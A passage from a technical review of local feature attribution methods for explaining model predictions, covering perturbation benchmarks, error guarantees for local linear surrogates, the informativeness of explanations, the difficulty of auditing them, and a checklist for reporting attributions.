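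Han and colleagues also sketch a new method, SparseSmoothGrad, to show how a user can design an explanation. It adds a penalty λ for each nonzero weight to SmoothGrad's loss. The new loss has a simple closed-form solution, although they write that it has none. SmoothGrad's loss is a constant plus ‖w − m‖², where m is the average gradient, so setting the weight of feature i to zero instead of mᵢ adds mᵢ² to the loss and removes the penalty λ. The best fit therefore keeps the scores whose squares exceed λ and sets the others to zero. With σ = 1 and λ = 20, the scores for the example function change from (11, 4) to (11, 0).

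SparseSmoothGrad fails the recovery test. With λ = 5, it returns (3, 0) for 3x1 + 2x2 instead of (3, 2). A user who wants a short explanation may reasonably accept that, in which case model recovery can't be a requirement for every good explanation.

### Contributions as a legitimate answer

The scores (3, 4) fail the test, but they are correct as contributions, just as the weights (3, 2) are correct as slopes. A loan applicant needs contributions if she asks why her score differs from a reference applicant's, and slopes if she asks how her score would respond to a small rise in income.

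We could equally design a test for contributions, which would require each score for a linear model to equal the change in output when that feature moves from the baseline to its actual value. The five methods that failed the model-recovery test would pass this one, and the other three would fail because their scores, (3, 2), sum to 5, not 7.

One argument for model recovery over this symmetric test is that a linear model's weights apply at every input, while its contributions are specific to one input and one baseline. At (2, 1) the contributions are (6, 2), which ranks x1 first instead of x2. Someone who wants to predict the model's output elsewhere can use the weights (3, 2) directly, but would have to divide the contributions (3, 4) by the input first. The recovery test is therefore a reasonable requirement for a surrogate that is used in place of f, but it is not a good reason to reject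 a method that reports contributions.

### The set-up of the experiments

Han and colleagues ran three experiments on two datasets. The first, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 observations of 193 countries between 2000 and 2015. The models predict life expectancy from 20 features, including gross domestic product, infant mortality and immunisation rates. The second dataset has 9,871 applications for a home equity line of credit (HELOC), a loan secured by the value of a house. The models use 24 features to predict whether the applicant made payments without being 90 days overdue. Han and colleagues treated all of these features as continuous, including counts such as the number of trades.

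On each dataset they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, which had three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units each. The networks gained little from their extra flexibility. On the WHO data, their squared errors on test data were 16% to 17% lower than linear regression's. On the HELOC data, all three were 75% accurate, compared with 74% for logistic regression.

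Han and colleagues explained the predictions for 100 test points per model, using 1,000 perturbations per point for the methods that sample them. Their published code computes seven of the eight methods (all but C-LIME) in two ways, with the Captum library and as an LFA fit. For the LFA versions, they fitted g by gradient descent on 80% of the perturbations and chose the final fit by its performance on the other 20%.

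### Experiments 1 and 2: matching the library and recovering the weights

In the first experiment, Han and colleagues compared the Captum explanations with the LFA versions. They measured the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between scores, and the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two explanations. For the three-layer network on the WHO data, the distances were smallest between the two versions of the same method. The other models and datasets gave similar results.

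This result supports the theory less than it may seem to. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the equivalence holds mostly by definition, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, so a match mainly confirms that the code is correct. If the model is close to linear, as these networks probably were, all five methods with multiplicative noise return nearly the same scores, so a match also can't rule out a mistake in one method's neighborhood.

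The distances also showed two clusters of methods that gave similar explanations. One contained SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients, which return w for a linear model, and the other contained the remaining five methods, which return w ⊙ x0.

The second experiment tested recovery directly. Han and colleagues explained the linear regression on the WHO data and compared the scores with the model's weights and with those weights multiplied by the input. SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients returned the weights, and the other five methods returned the products. Using logistic regression for both f and g on the HELOC data gave the same pattern. The outcome for a linear model follows from the algebra, so this experiment also checks the implementations.

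### Experiment 3: perturbation tests

The third experiment, a perturbation test, could have come out differently. This kind of test changes the features that an explanation ranks highest or lowest and measures how much the prediction moves. If the ranking is good, changing the highest-ranked features moves the prediction a lot, and changing the lowest-ranked features moves it little. Han and colleagues changed the features in two ways, by setting them to zero and by adding Gaussian noise, and recorded the absolute change in the prediction.

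LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best with zeroing, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best with Gaussian noise. This held for top and bottom features and across datasets and models. Han and colleagues say this illustrates their no-free-lunch theorem, with each method doing well on the kind of neighborhood it was fitted to.

Gradient × Input doesn't fit this interpretation. Its neighborhood shrinks to x0, like that of Vanilla Gradients, so fully zeroing a feature moves the input far outside it. Yet Gradient × Input did well with zeroing and Vanilla Gradients did not, even though the two methods differ only in scale.

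Scale alone produces the whole pattern in the linear model 3x1 + 2x2 at the point (1, 2). The table shows the average absolute change in output when we perturb one feature.

| Perturbation | Change from x1 | Change from x2 | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 3 | 4 | x2 |
| Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.16 | x1 |

Zeroing a feature changes the output by that feature's contribution, so the scores (3, 4) rank the features correctly for this test. Adding noise of equal size to each feature changes the output in proportion to the feature's weight, so the correct scores for that test are (3, 2). The neighborhoods don't affect either ranking, because every method's surrogate equals f on all of them.

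Han and colleagues ran the perturbation tests on linear regression as well as on the networks, and they describe the results as consistent across models. But the theorem doesn't apply to a linear f, as they acknowledge. For such a model, the remaining choice is whether to report the weights or the weights times the input.

With a strongly nonlinear model, the methods may not split into the same groups. For the example function at (1, 2), zeroing x1 lowers the output by 5 and zeroing x2 lowers it by 4. Vanilla Gradients, with (7, 4), ranks x1 first and would pass a test on the single top feature. Gradient × Input, with (7, 8), and Integrated Gradients, with (2.33, 2.67), rank x2 first and would fail it. This is the opposite of what Han and colleagues found. We would expect the clean split in their experiment if their networks were nearly linear around the test points, and near-linearity would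 also fit the small gains in accuracy.

A perturbation test should first put all scores on one scale to isolate the effect of the neighborhood. A test that zeroes features should multiply the SmoothGrad scores by the input before ranking the features, and one that adds noise should divide the Integrated Gradients scores by the input. The infidelity measurements by Yeh and colleagues on ImageNet come close to such a comparison. With all scores on the contribution scale, the gradient and Integrated Gradients did almost equally well, so little difference remained between averaging gradients along a path and taking the gradient at a single point.

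### Benchmarks that depend on the perturbation

Perturbation tests are also the usual way to compare attribution methods on images. In Deletion, the tester replaces pixels with a baseline, from the highest score to the lowest, and adds up the model's outputs along the way. A low total is good. In Insertion, the tester starts from the baseline image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high total is good.

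*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) derives which methods are optimal for linear models under each kind of replacement. When zeros replace the pixels, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion minimise the Deletion score, because they rank inputs by their contribution to the output and the best order removes the largest contribution first. In the model 3x1 + 2x2 at (1, 2), x1 contributes 3 and x2 contributes 4. Removing x2 first gives the outputs 3 and 0, which sum to 3, while removing x1 first gives 4 and 0, which sum to 4.

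When the tester instead adds noise drawn uniformly from [0, 1], Picard and colleagues state that the gradient and SmoothGrad minimise the score. Their proof has a sign error. The noise is never negative, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. In the example, starting with x1, which has the larger weight, gives expected outputs of 8.5 and 9.5, while starting with x2 gives 8 and 9.5, so ordering by weight gives the worse score. The statement becomes true if the test measures the size of the change instead of the drop, as Han and colleagues do. The methods then split into the same two groups as in the third experiment, again because of scale alone.

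The measurements by Picard and colleagues don't depend on this proof. They compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the network ResNet50. Their baselines included constant colours, noise and local averages. The Deletion ranking changed substantially with the baseline. The Insertion ranking was steadier, but about 80% of the Insertion score came from images far from what the network normally sees, so a method can do well just by quickly moving the images out of that region. With a vision transformer instead of ResNet50, the Deletion ranking was just as unreliable and the Insertion ranking was slightly unstable. Subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score, a remedy proposed in earlier work, did not remove the dependence on the baseline.

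Other recent evidence is more mixed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They used Grad-CAM and several methods based on the network's attention weights, none of which are among the eight. They removed image patches either by replacing them with a very dark value, a very bright value or the lowest intensity in the image, or by attention masking, which excludes a patch from the network's computations.

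Among the class-specific methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the two lowest Deletion scores under all four kinds of removal. Their order changed, but each time their scores differed by at most 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlapped. These results support a weaker claim than the abstract's statement that the rankings depended strongly on the kind of removal.

The choice had a larger effect on whether the test could detect a good explanation. With the dark value, which lay outside the range of the test images, removing patches in random order scored 0.355, the best method scored 0.346, and one method did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. Poolpol and colleagues suspect that the extreme values produced inputs so unusual that the model's confidence collapsed regardless of which patches were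 removed. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) likewise found that existing perturbation tests often failed to separate accepted attribution methods from randomly generated maps. A benchmark should therefore report the score of a random ranking, since differences between methods mean little if a random ranking scores as well as they do.

### When the test repeats the method

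A method can also score well because the test perturbs features in the same way as the method. Pereira and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion on 32 tabular datasets. One of their measures, Faithfulness Estimate, rates from −1 to 1 how well the scores agree with the changes in output when the tester perturbs the features. For inputs that all models classified correctly, they grouped the results by the models' performance. The group averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for occlusion, from 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. They attribute occlusion's high values to the similarity between the method and the measure. An occlusion score is the change in output after replacing one feature, so a test that replaces features one at a time largely repeats the calculation.

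Pereira and colleagues suggest that LIME did poorly because it is sensitive to the kernel width. Another possible explanation is scale, because they ran LIME with Gaussian samples around the input, which normally gives slopes, whereas replacing a feature measures its contribution. If the baseline is the feature's average, as in their version of occlusion, any feature below its average has a contribution with the opposite sign to its slope. Slopes and contributions can then be almost uncorrelated, even for a linear model that LIME fits perfectly. The three methods were nearly equal on a second measure, Selectivity, which removes features in order of their scores.

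Sarpong and Commey point to a measure tied even more directly to the method. It compares the sum of the scores with the change in output from the baseline to the input, so every method that satisfies completeness passes automatically, and the measure penalises the others. For 3x1 + 2x2, the exact weights, 3 and 2, would fail.

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input lose this kind of advantage when a test doesn't use their baseline. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that both often score low under ROAR and ROAD. In ROAR, the tester retrains the model after removing pixels. In ROAD, the tester replaces the removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their surroundings. ROAD therefore measures the effect of changing pixels to their filled-in values, while scores relative to zero describe the effect of changing them to zero. The survey also reports that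 several tests rank methods differently when the tester removes the least important pixels first, so the ranking can depend on the removal order as well as the replacement.

Some papers now repeat their tests with a second perturbation. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does so because Deletion and Insertion scores are sensitive to such settings. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents an attribution method for a type of image network, chose in advance to replace pixels with the average colour in its main test, then repeated the test with blurred pixels on the same attributions and 1,000 images. This guards against choosing the most flattering replacement afterwards. But both tests measure what a pixel contributes relative to a reference value. A method could score best on both and still rank pixels wrongly for small changes in their values, which only a test with small noise would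 reveal.

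## What a local linear fit tells a reader about the model

The best linear fit on a neighborhood can still be poor, as LIME's near-zero R² on photographs showed. Readers of an attribution usually can't tell, because they get a heatmap or a ranked list without the neighborhood or the fit's error. Sarpong and Commey note that users rarely see the mathematical choices behind the scores.

### How large the error is

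Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) prove an error guarantee for short linear explanations. Their features are yes-or-no statements, such as "income is at least 65,000", coded as 1 or −1, and the output of f lies between −1 and 1. The surrogate g has at most k nonzero weights, counting the intercept, and must equal f at the input x0. They perturb the input by randomly flipping features, and each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−c)), so a larger c means a more local neighborhood. LIME's neighborhood has the same form under squared L2 distance, with 1/σ² in place of c, but LIME only switches features off.

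They define two errors. The fidelity error is a quarter of LFA's expected squared-error loss:

F = E[ ¼ (g(x) − f(x))² ]

The relevance error covers only the perturbed inputs to which g assigns the same output as to x0:

R = E[ ¼ (f(x) − f(x0))² | g(x) = g(x0) ]

Suppose a model approves a loan, and the explanation uses only the applicant's income and debt ratio. A relevance error of 0.02 then means that the model would reject 2% of the applicants who match on both. The guarantee is

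R ≤ (1 + e^(−c))^k · F

The proof starts from g(x0) = f(x0), which makes the two losses identical on inputs where g(x) = g(x0). F is therefore at least R times the probability of those inputs. That probability is at least (1 + e^(−c))^(−k), because g can't change unless one of its k features flips. For k = 5, the factor in the guarantee is 4.8 at c = 1 and 1.3 at c = 3.

The guarantee is useful only if the fidelity error F is small. Koriche and colleagues measured F for neural networks on 16 tabular datasets. They used ten inputs per dataset, k = 5, and c = 1, which flips about 27% of the features. On the eight classification datasets, their more exact algorithm had average errors between 0.10 and 0.22. The best constant surrogate never has an error above 0.25 when the outputs are −1 and 1. On Nomao, LIME had an error of 0.190, the lowest of the three methods limited to five weights. Its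 surrogates therefore explained at most 24% of the variation in the output on average.

LIME had a lower fidelity error than the anchored fits on most datasets because it doesn't have to match f at x0, and it didn't match f there in any of the 160 cases. But its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets. On COMPAS, for example, LIME had a fidelity error of 0.094 and a relevance error of 0.137, compared with 0.104 and 0.070 for the more exact algorithm. The relevance error favours anchored methods by design, but the comparison shows that a surrogate can fit better on average and still fit worse on the inputs it treats as equivalent to x0.

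### Error, locality and sample size

Koriche and colleagues also varied c from 0, where all inputs are equally likely, to 1.75, where about one feature in seven flips. The relevance error fell by a factor of about three on the census dataset Adult and 1.7 on two regression datasets. Narrower neighborhoods are generally easier to fit, which explains part of this drop.

On COMPAS the error did not fall steadily. Koriche and colleagues suggest that the network had little local structure to capture, since it misclassified about 40% of held-out defendants. But an inaccurate network can still be easy to fit, as one that always gave the same answer would be. At c = 1, the more exact algorithm had a lower fidelity error on COMPAS than on any of the other seven classification datasets. Chance is another possible explanation, because the relevance errors of the ten inputs had a mean of 0.070 and a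 spread of 0.130.

The guarantees from Koriche and colleagues require far more perturbations than were needed in practice. For the faster of their two algorithms on Adult, with a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 10¹¹ perturbations. Their formula for the exact algorithm gives about 2.4 × 10⁸. These numbers are so large because the guarantees have to hold for every admissible explanation at once, in the worst case. Koriche and colleagues say about 10³ perturbations are enough in practice, although the error on Adult kept falling until about 5,000.

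Checking one finished explanation takes far fewer perturbations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, about 18,400 fresh perturbations are enough to estimate its fidelity error to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features, if we clip the surrogate's outputs to between −1 and 1. In the experiments with 5,000 perturbations, the average errors on fresh perturbations were within 0.005 of those on the perturbations used for fitting. Anyone who can run f can therefore measure and report the error with little computation.

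### When an explanation narrows down the model

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies what a reader can infer about f at inputs other than x0. The reader starts with a class of possible functions, such as all decision trees of depth 3. Learning f(x0) rules out some of them, and learning the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the set of functions consistent with both has a lower Rademacher complexity than the set consistent with f(x0) alone.

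Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. We draw n inputs from the data distribution, label each one 1 or −1 by flipping a coin, and look for the function in the set that agrees best with the labels. The complexity is the average agreement:

E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ sᵢ·h(xᵢ) ]

where sᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 if the set can fit any labels and 0 if it contains a single function.

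For linear functions, the gradient is as informative as possible, because f(x0) and the gradient together determine f. For trees of depth 3, the gradient is zero at almost every input. A zero gradient at x0 rules out only the trees that split exactly there, so the set of trees the model could be remains just as complex.

The gradient is also uninformative if f may be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. To prove this, we start with the function that best fits the random labels among those with the correct value at x0. The sampled inputs almost surely don't include x0, so some small ball around x0 contains none of them. We can change the function inside that ball so that its gradient at x0 equals that of f. This doesn't affect the fit to the labels, so knowing the gradient doesn't reduce the complexity.

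A very small change in the output can cause a large change in the gradient. Adding 100·u·exp(−u²/r²) to the example function, with u = x1 − 1 and r = 0.00001, raises the score of x1 at (1, 2) from 7 to 107 but changes the output by less than 0.0005 at every point.

Integrated Gradients has the same limitation, although Günther and colleagues suggest that it might behave differently because its path covers a larger region. With two or more features, a random sample almost surely misses the path, so a function can match f in a thin tube around it, which fixes all the scores, and still fit the labels elsewhere. The same is true of KernelSHAP and occlusion with a single baseline, which use f only at a finite number of masked inputs.

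Averaging absent features over the data doesn't solve the problem either. Günther and colleagues prove that the resulting SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. These values depend only on the average of f and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x0. A deep enough tree can fit the labels in tiny regions that avoid those inputs. If the depth is limited, SHAP values become informative once n is large enough.

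### What makes a gradient informative

The gradient becomes informative if there are limits on its length and on how fast it changes from one input to the next. A limit on length alone isn't enough, since the slope could still change abruptly next to x0. Limiting the rate of change as well allows the reader to extrapolate. Within 0.1 of (1, 2), the gradient of the example function changes by at most 9.1 per unit of distance. A reader who knows this can use the plain gradient to predict the output anywhere in that region to within 0.05.

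Even if f is simple on a large scale, its gradient may be uninformative. Günther and colleagues consider functions that stay within ε of a linear function but may have steep, tiny wiggles, and the gradient at one input may reflect only a wiggle. They expect the same for gradients smoothed over small neighborhoods. Over a wide neighborhood, though, the wiggles matter little. With one feature and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the slopes from C-LIME and SmoothGrad differ from the slope of the underlying line by at most 0.8ε/σ, which is 0.008 when ε = 0.01 and σ = 1. A reader can apply this bound only if the report includes σ.

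Extending an explanation to a region can also make it informative. In this proposal, the provider supplies the gradient with a radius r and a constant δ, and attests that the gradients at any two inputs within r of x0 differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. This explanation is informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients, while the gradient alone is not.

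Declaring the neighborhood of an LFA fit doesn't provide this guarantee, because it only identifies where the fit was made. The provider would also have to bound the error there. Suppose g is within ε of f throughout a region that contains a share q of the data, and we otherwise know only that f's outputs lie between −1 and 1. The complexity then falls from 1 to at most 1 − q(1 − ε), because inside the region a candidate function can deviate from g by only ε to match a label. For q = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.991, because the explanation is informative about only 1% of the inputs.

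The definition is also strict about exceptions. An anchor is an explanation in the form of a rule, such as "income above 65,000 and debt ratio below 30%", under which f mostly gives the same label as at x0. Günther and colleagues prove that any anchor with exceptions is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. Yet if 99% of the inputs that satisfy the rule have the same label, a reader can predict the label of a random one with 99% accuracy. The anchor is uninformative in their sense because any of the sampled inputs could be an exception. Similarly, an average error over a neighborhood limits how often the surrogate can be badly wrong, but doesn't show where in the neighborhood it is wrong.

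### How much data an outside auditor needs

A bank that explains its loan decisions could invent the explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study whether outsiders could detect this. Their auditor sees a random sample of inputs from the data distribution, each with its prediction and explanation, but can't run the model on new inputs. The model is a binary classifier, and each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier meant to match the model in that region.

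An explanation counts as bad if its classifier disagrees with f on at least a share γ of the data in its region. The auditor must estimate the share of inputs with bad explanations. The difficulty of this estimate depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of the data that any region contains.

The main theorem holds for any auditor and any data distribution with, roughly speaking, at least one continuous feature. If γ is below 1/3 and the error tolerances are below 1/48, there is always a classifier and a set of explanations for which the auditor fails with probability at least 1/3, unless n is at least roughly proportional to 1/λ. A second theorem gives an auditor that succeeds with a number of inputs also roughly proportional to 1/λ, using half of the data to check the explanations of the other half. If the smallest region contains a millionth of the data, a million random inputs include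 only about one from that region.

In high dimensions, a linear explanation may be accurate only in extremely small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres, where the middle sphere has one label and the other two have the opposite label. For an input on the outer sphere, any linear explanation on a ball either disagrees with f on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 100 features, that share is about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

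These results concern the worst case, and some explanations are easier to check. The results also don't cover Shapley values, which don't specify a region or local classifier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg have to assume a region for gradients and SmoothGrad, because these methods don't provide one.

The obstacle to auditing is the auditor's limited access to the model. An auditor who can run f and knows the neighborhood can sample from it directly, so the size of the region no longer matters. This is the only option for most LFA neighborhoods, because real data almost never include inputs such as a photograph with half of its patches greyed out. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that auditing needs a third party with more access to the model, and that passing the audit would be necessary for trust but not sufficient.

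### Questions that the scores can't answer

Even a reader who trusts the scores may not be able to use them to answer a particular question. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Bilodeau and colleagues that, in general settings, attributions often fail as tests of whether a model has a given property.

Scores from LIME, or from any method that satisfies completeness, can fail to show how the output responds to a small change in the input. Take the functions x and 3x − 2x² at the input 1 with baseline 0. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every method that satisfies completeness gives x a score of 1. But a small increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second, so the score doesn't show the direction of the response. The problem remains when the model also contains a separate term in other features, if the method is linear in the model and gives unused features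 a score of zero, as Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP do. Running the model once more, at x = 1.01, shows the direction, giving 1.01 for the first function and about 0.99 for the second.

### The case for local fits

Defenders of local fits can accept these results and reply that a fit is meant to describe f only on its own neighborhood. Anyone with access to f can measure the fit's accuracy there, and Koriche and colleagues found that the error on the perturbations used for fitting was a good guide to the error on new ones. The user can also choose the neighborhood to suit the task. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* attributes the versatility of local explanations to this choice and the choice of surrogate class.

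A local linear fit can answer a narrow question well. Suppose a user wants to know how the example function responds when x1 varies by up to 0.1 around 1 and x2 stays at 2. A least-squares line fitted to that range has slope 7.01 and is off by at most 0.021, while the function's output ranges from 4.33 to 5.73. How the function behaves outside that range doesn't matter for this user's question.

For a black box, though, a finite number of runs can only estimate the average error, and can't rule out a narrow spike between the tested inputs without a guarantee of smoothness. The reply also shows only that the error is measurable. It may still be large, as it was on Nomao, where a user would need a narrower neighborhood or a richer surrogate.

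If the noise that defines the neighborhood produces unrealistic inputs, the surrogate may fit the model's erratic behavior on those inputs at the expense of realistic ones. "A Learning Theoretic Perspective" therefore proposes testing how well the explanations of nearby points predict the model's output at a real input. A low error on noisy copies but a high error on this test would suggest that the fit describes inputs that don't occur in practice.

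### What to report with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. For a local linear fit, a reader would need at least the following:

- the output that f represents, such as a probability or a class score
- the input, and the baseline if there is one
- the neighborhood, including the type of noise and its width for each feature
- the loss, and any weighting or penalty
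- the surrogate class, including whether it has an intercept or has to match f at the input
- the scale of the scores
- the number of perturbations, and how much the scores vary between runs
- the error on fresh perturbations, next to the error of the best constant surrogate
- the outputs of f and g at the input itself

If the report claims that the scores hold for other inputs in a region, it also needs a bound on the error throughout that region, or on how fast the gradient can change there.

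The table gives part of such a report for C-LIME on the example function at (1, 2), where f is 5. The typical error is the root mean square of f − g over the neighborhood.

| σ | Scores (slopes) | g at the input | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (7.04, 4) | 5.04 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | (8, 4) | 6 | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | (11, 4) | 9 | 6.6 | 0.76 |

x1 ranks first in all three rows, so a ranking alone would hide the differences between them. R² alone would also mislead, because at σ = 1 the surrogate explains about three quarters of the variation in the output, yet its typical error is larger than the prediction being explained.
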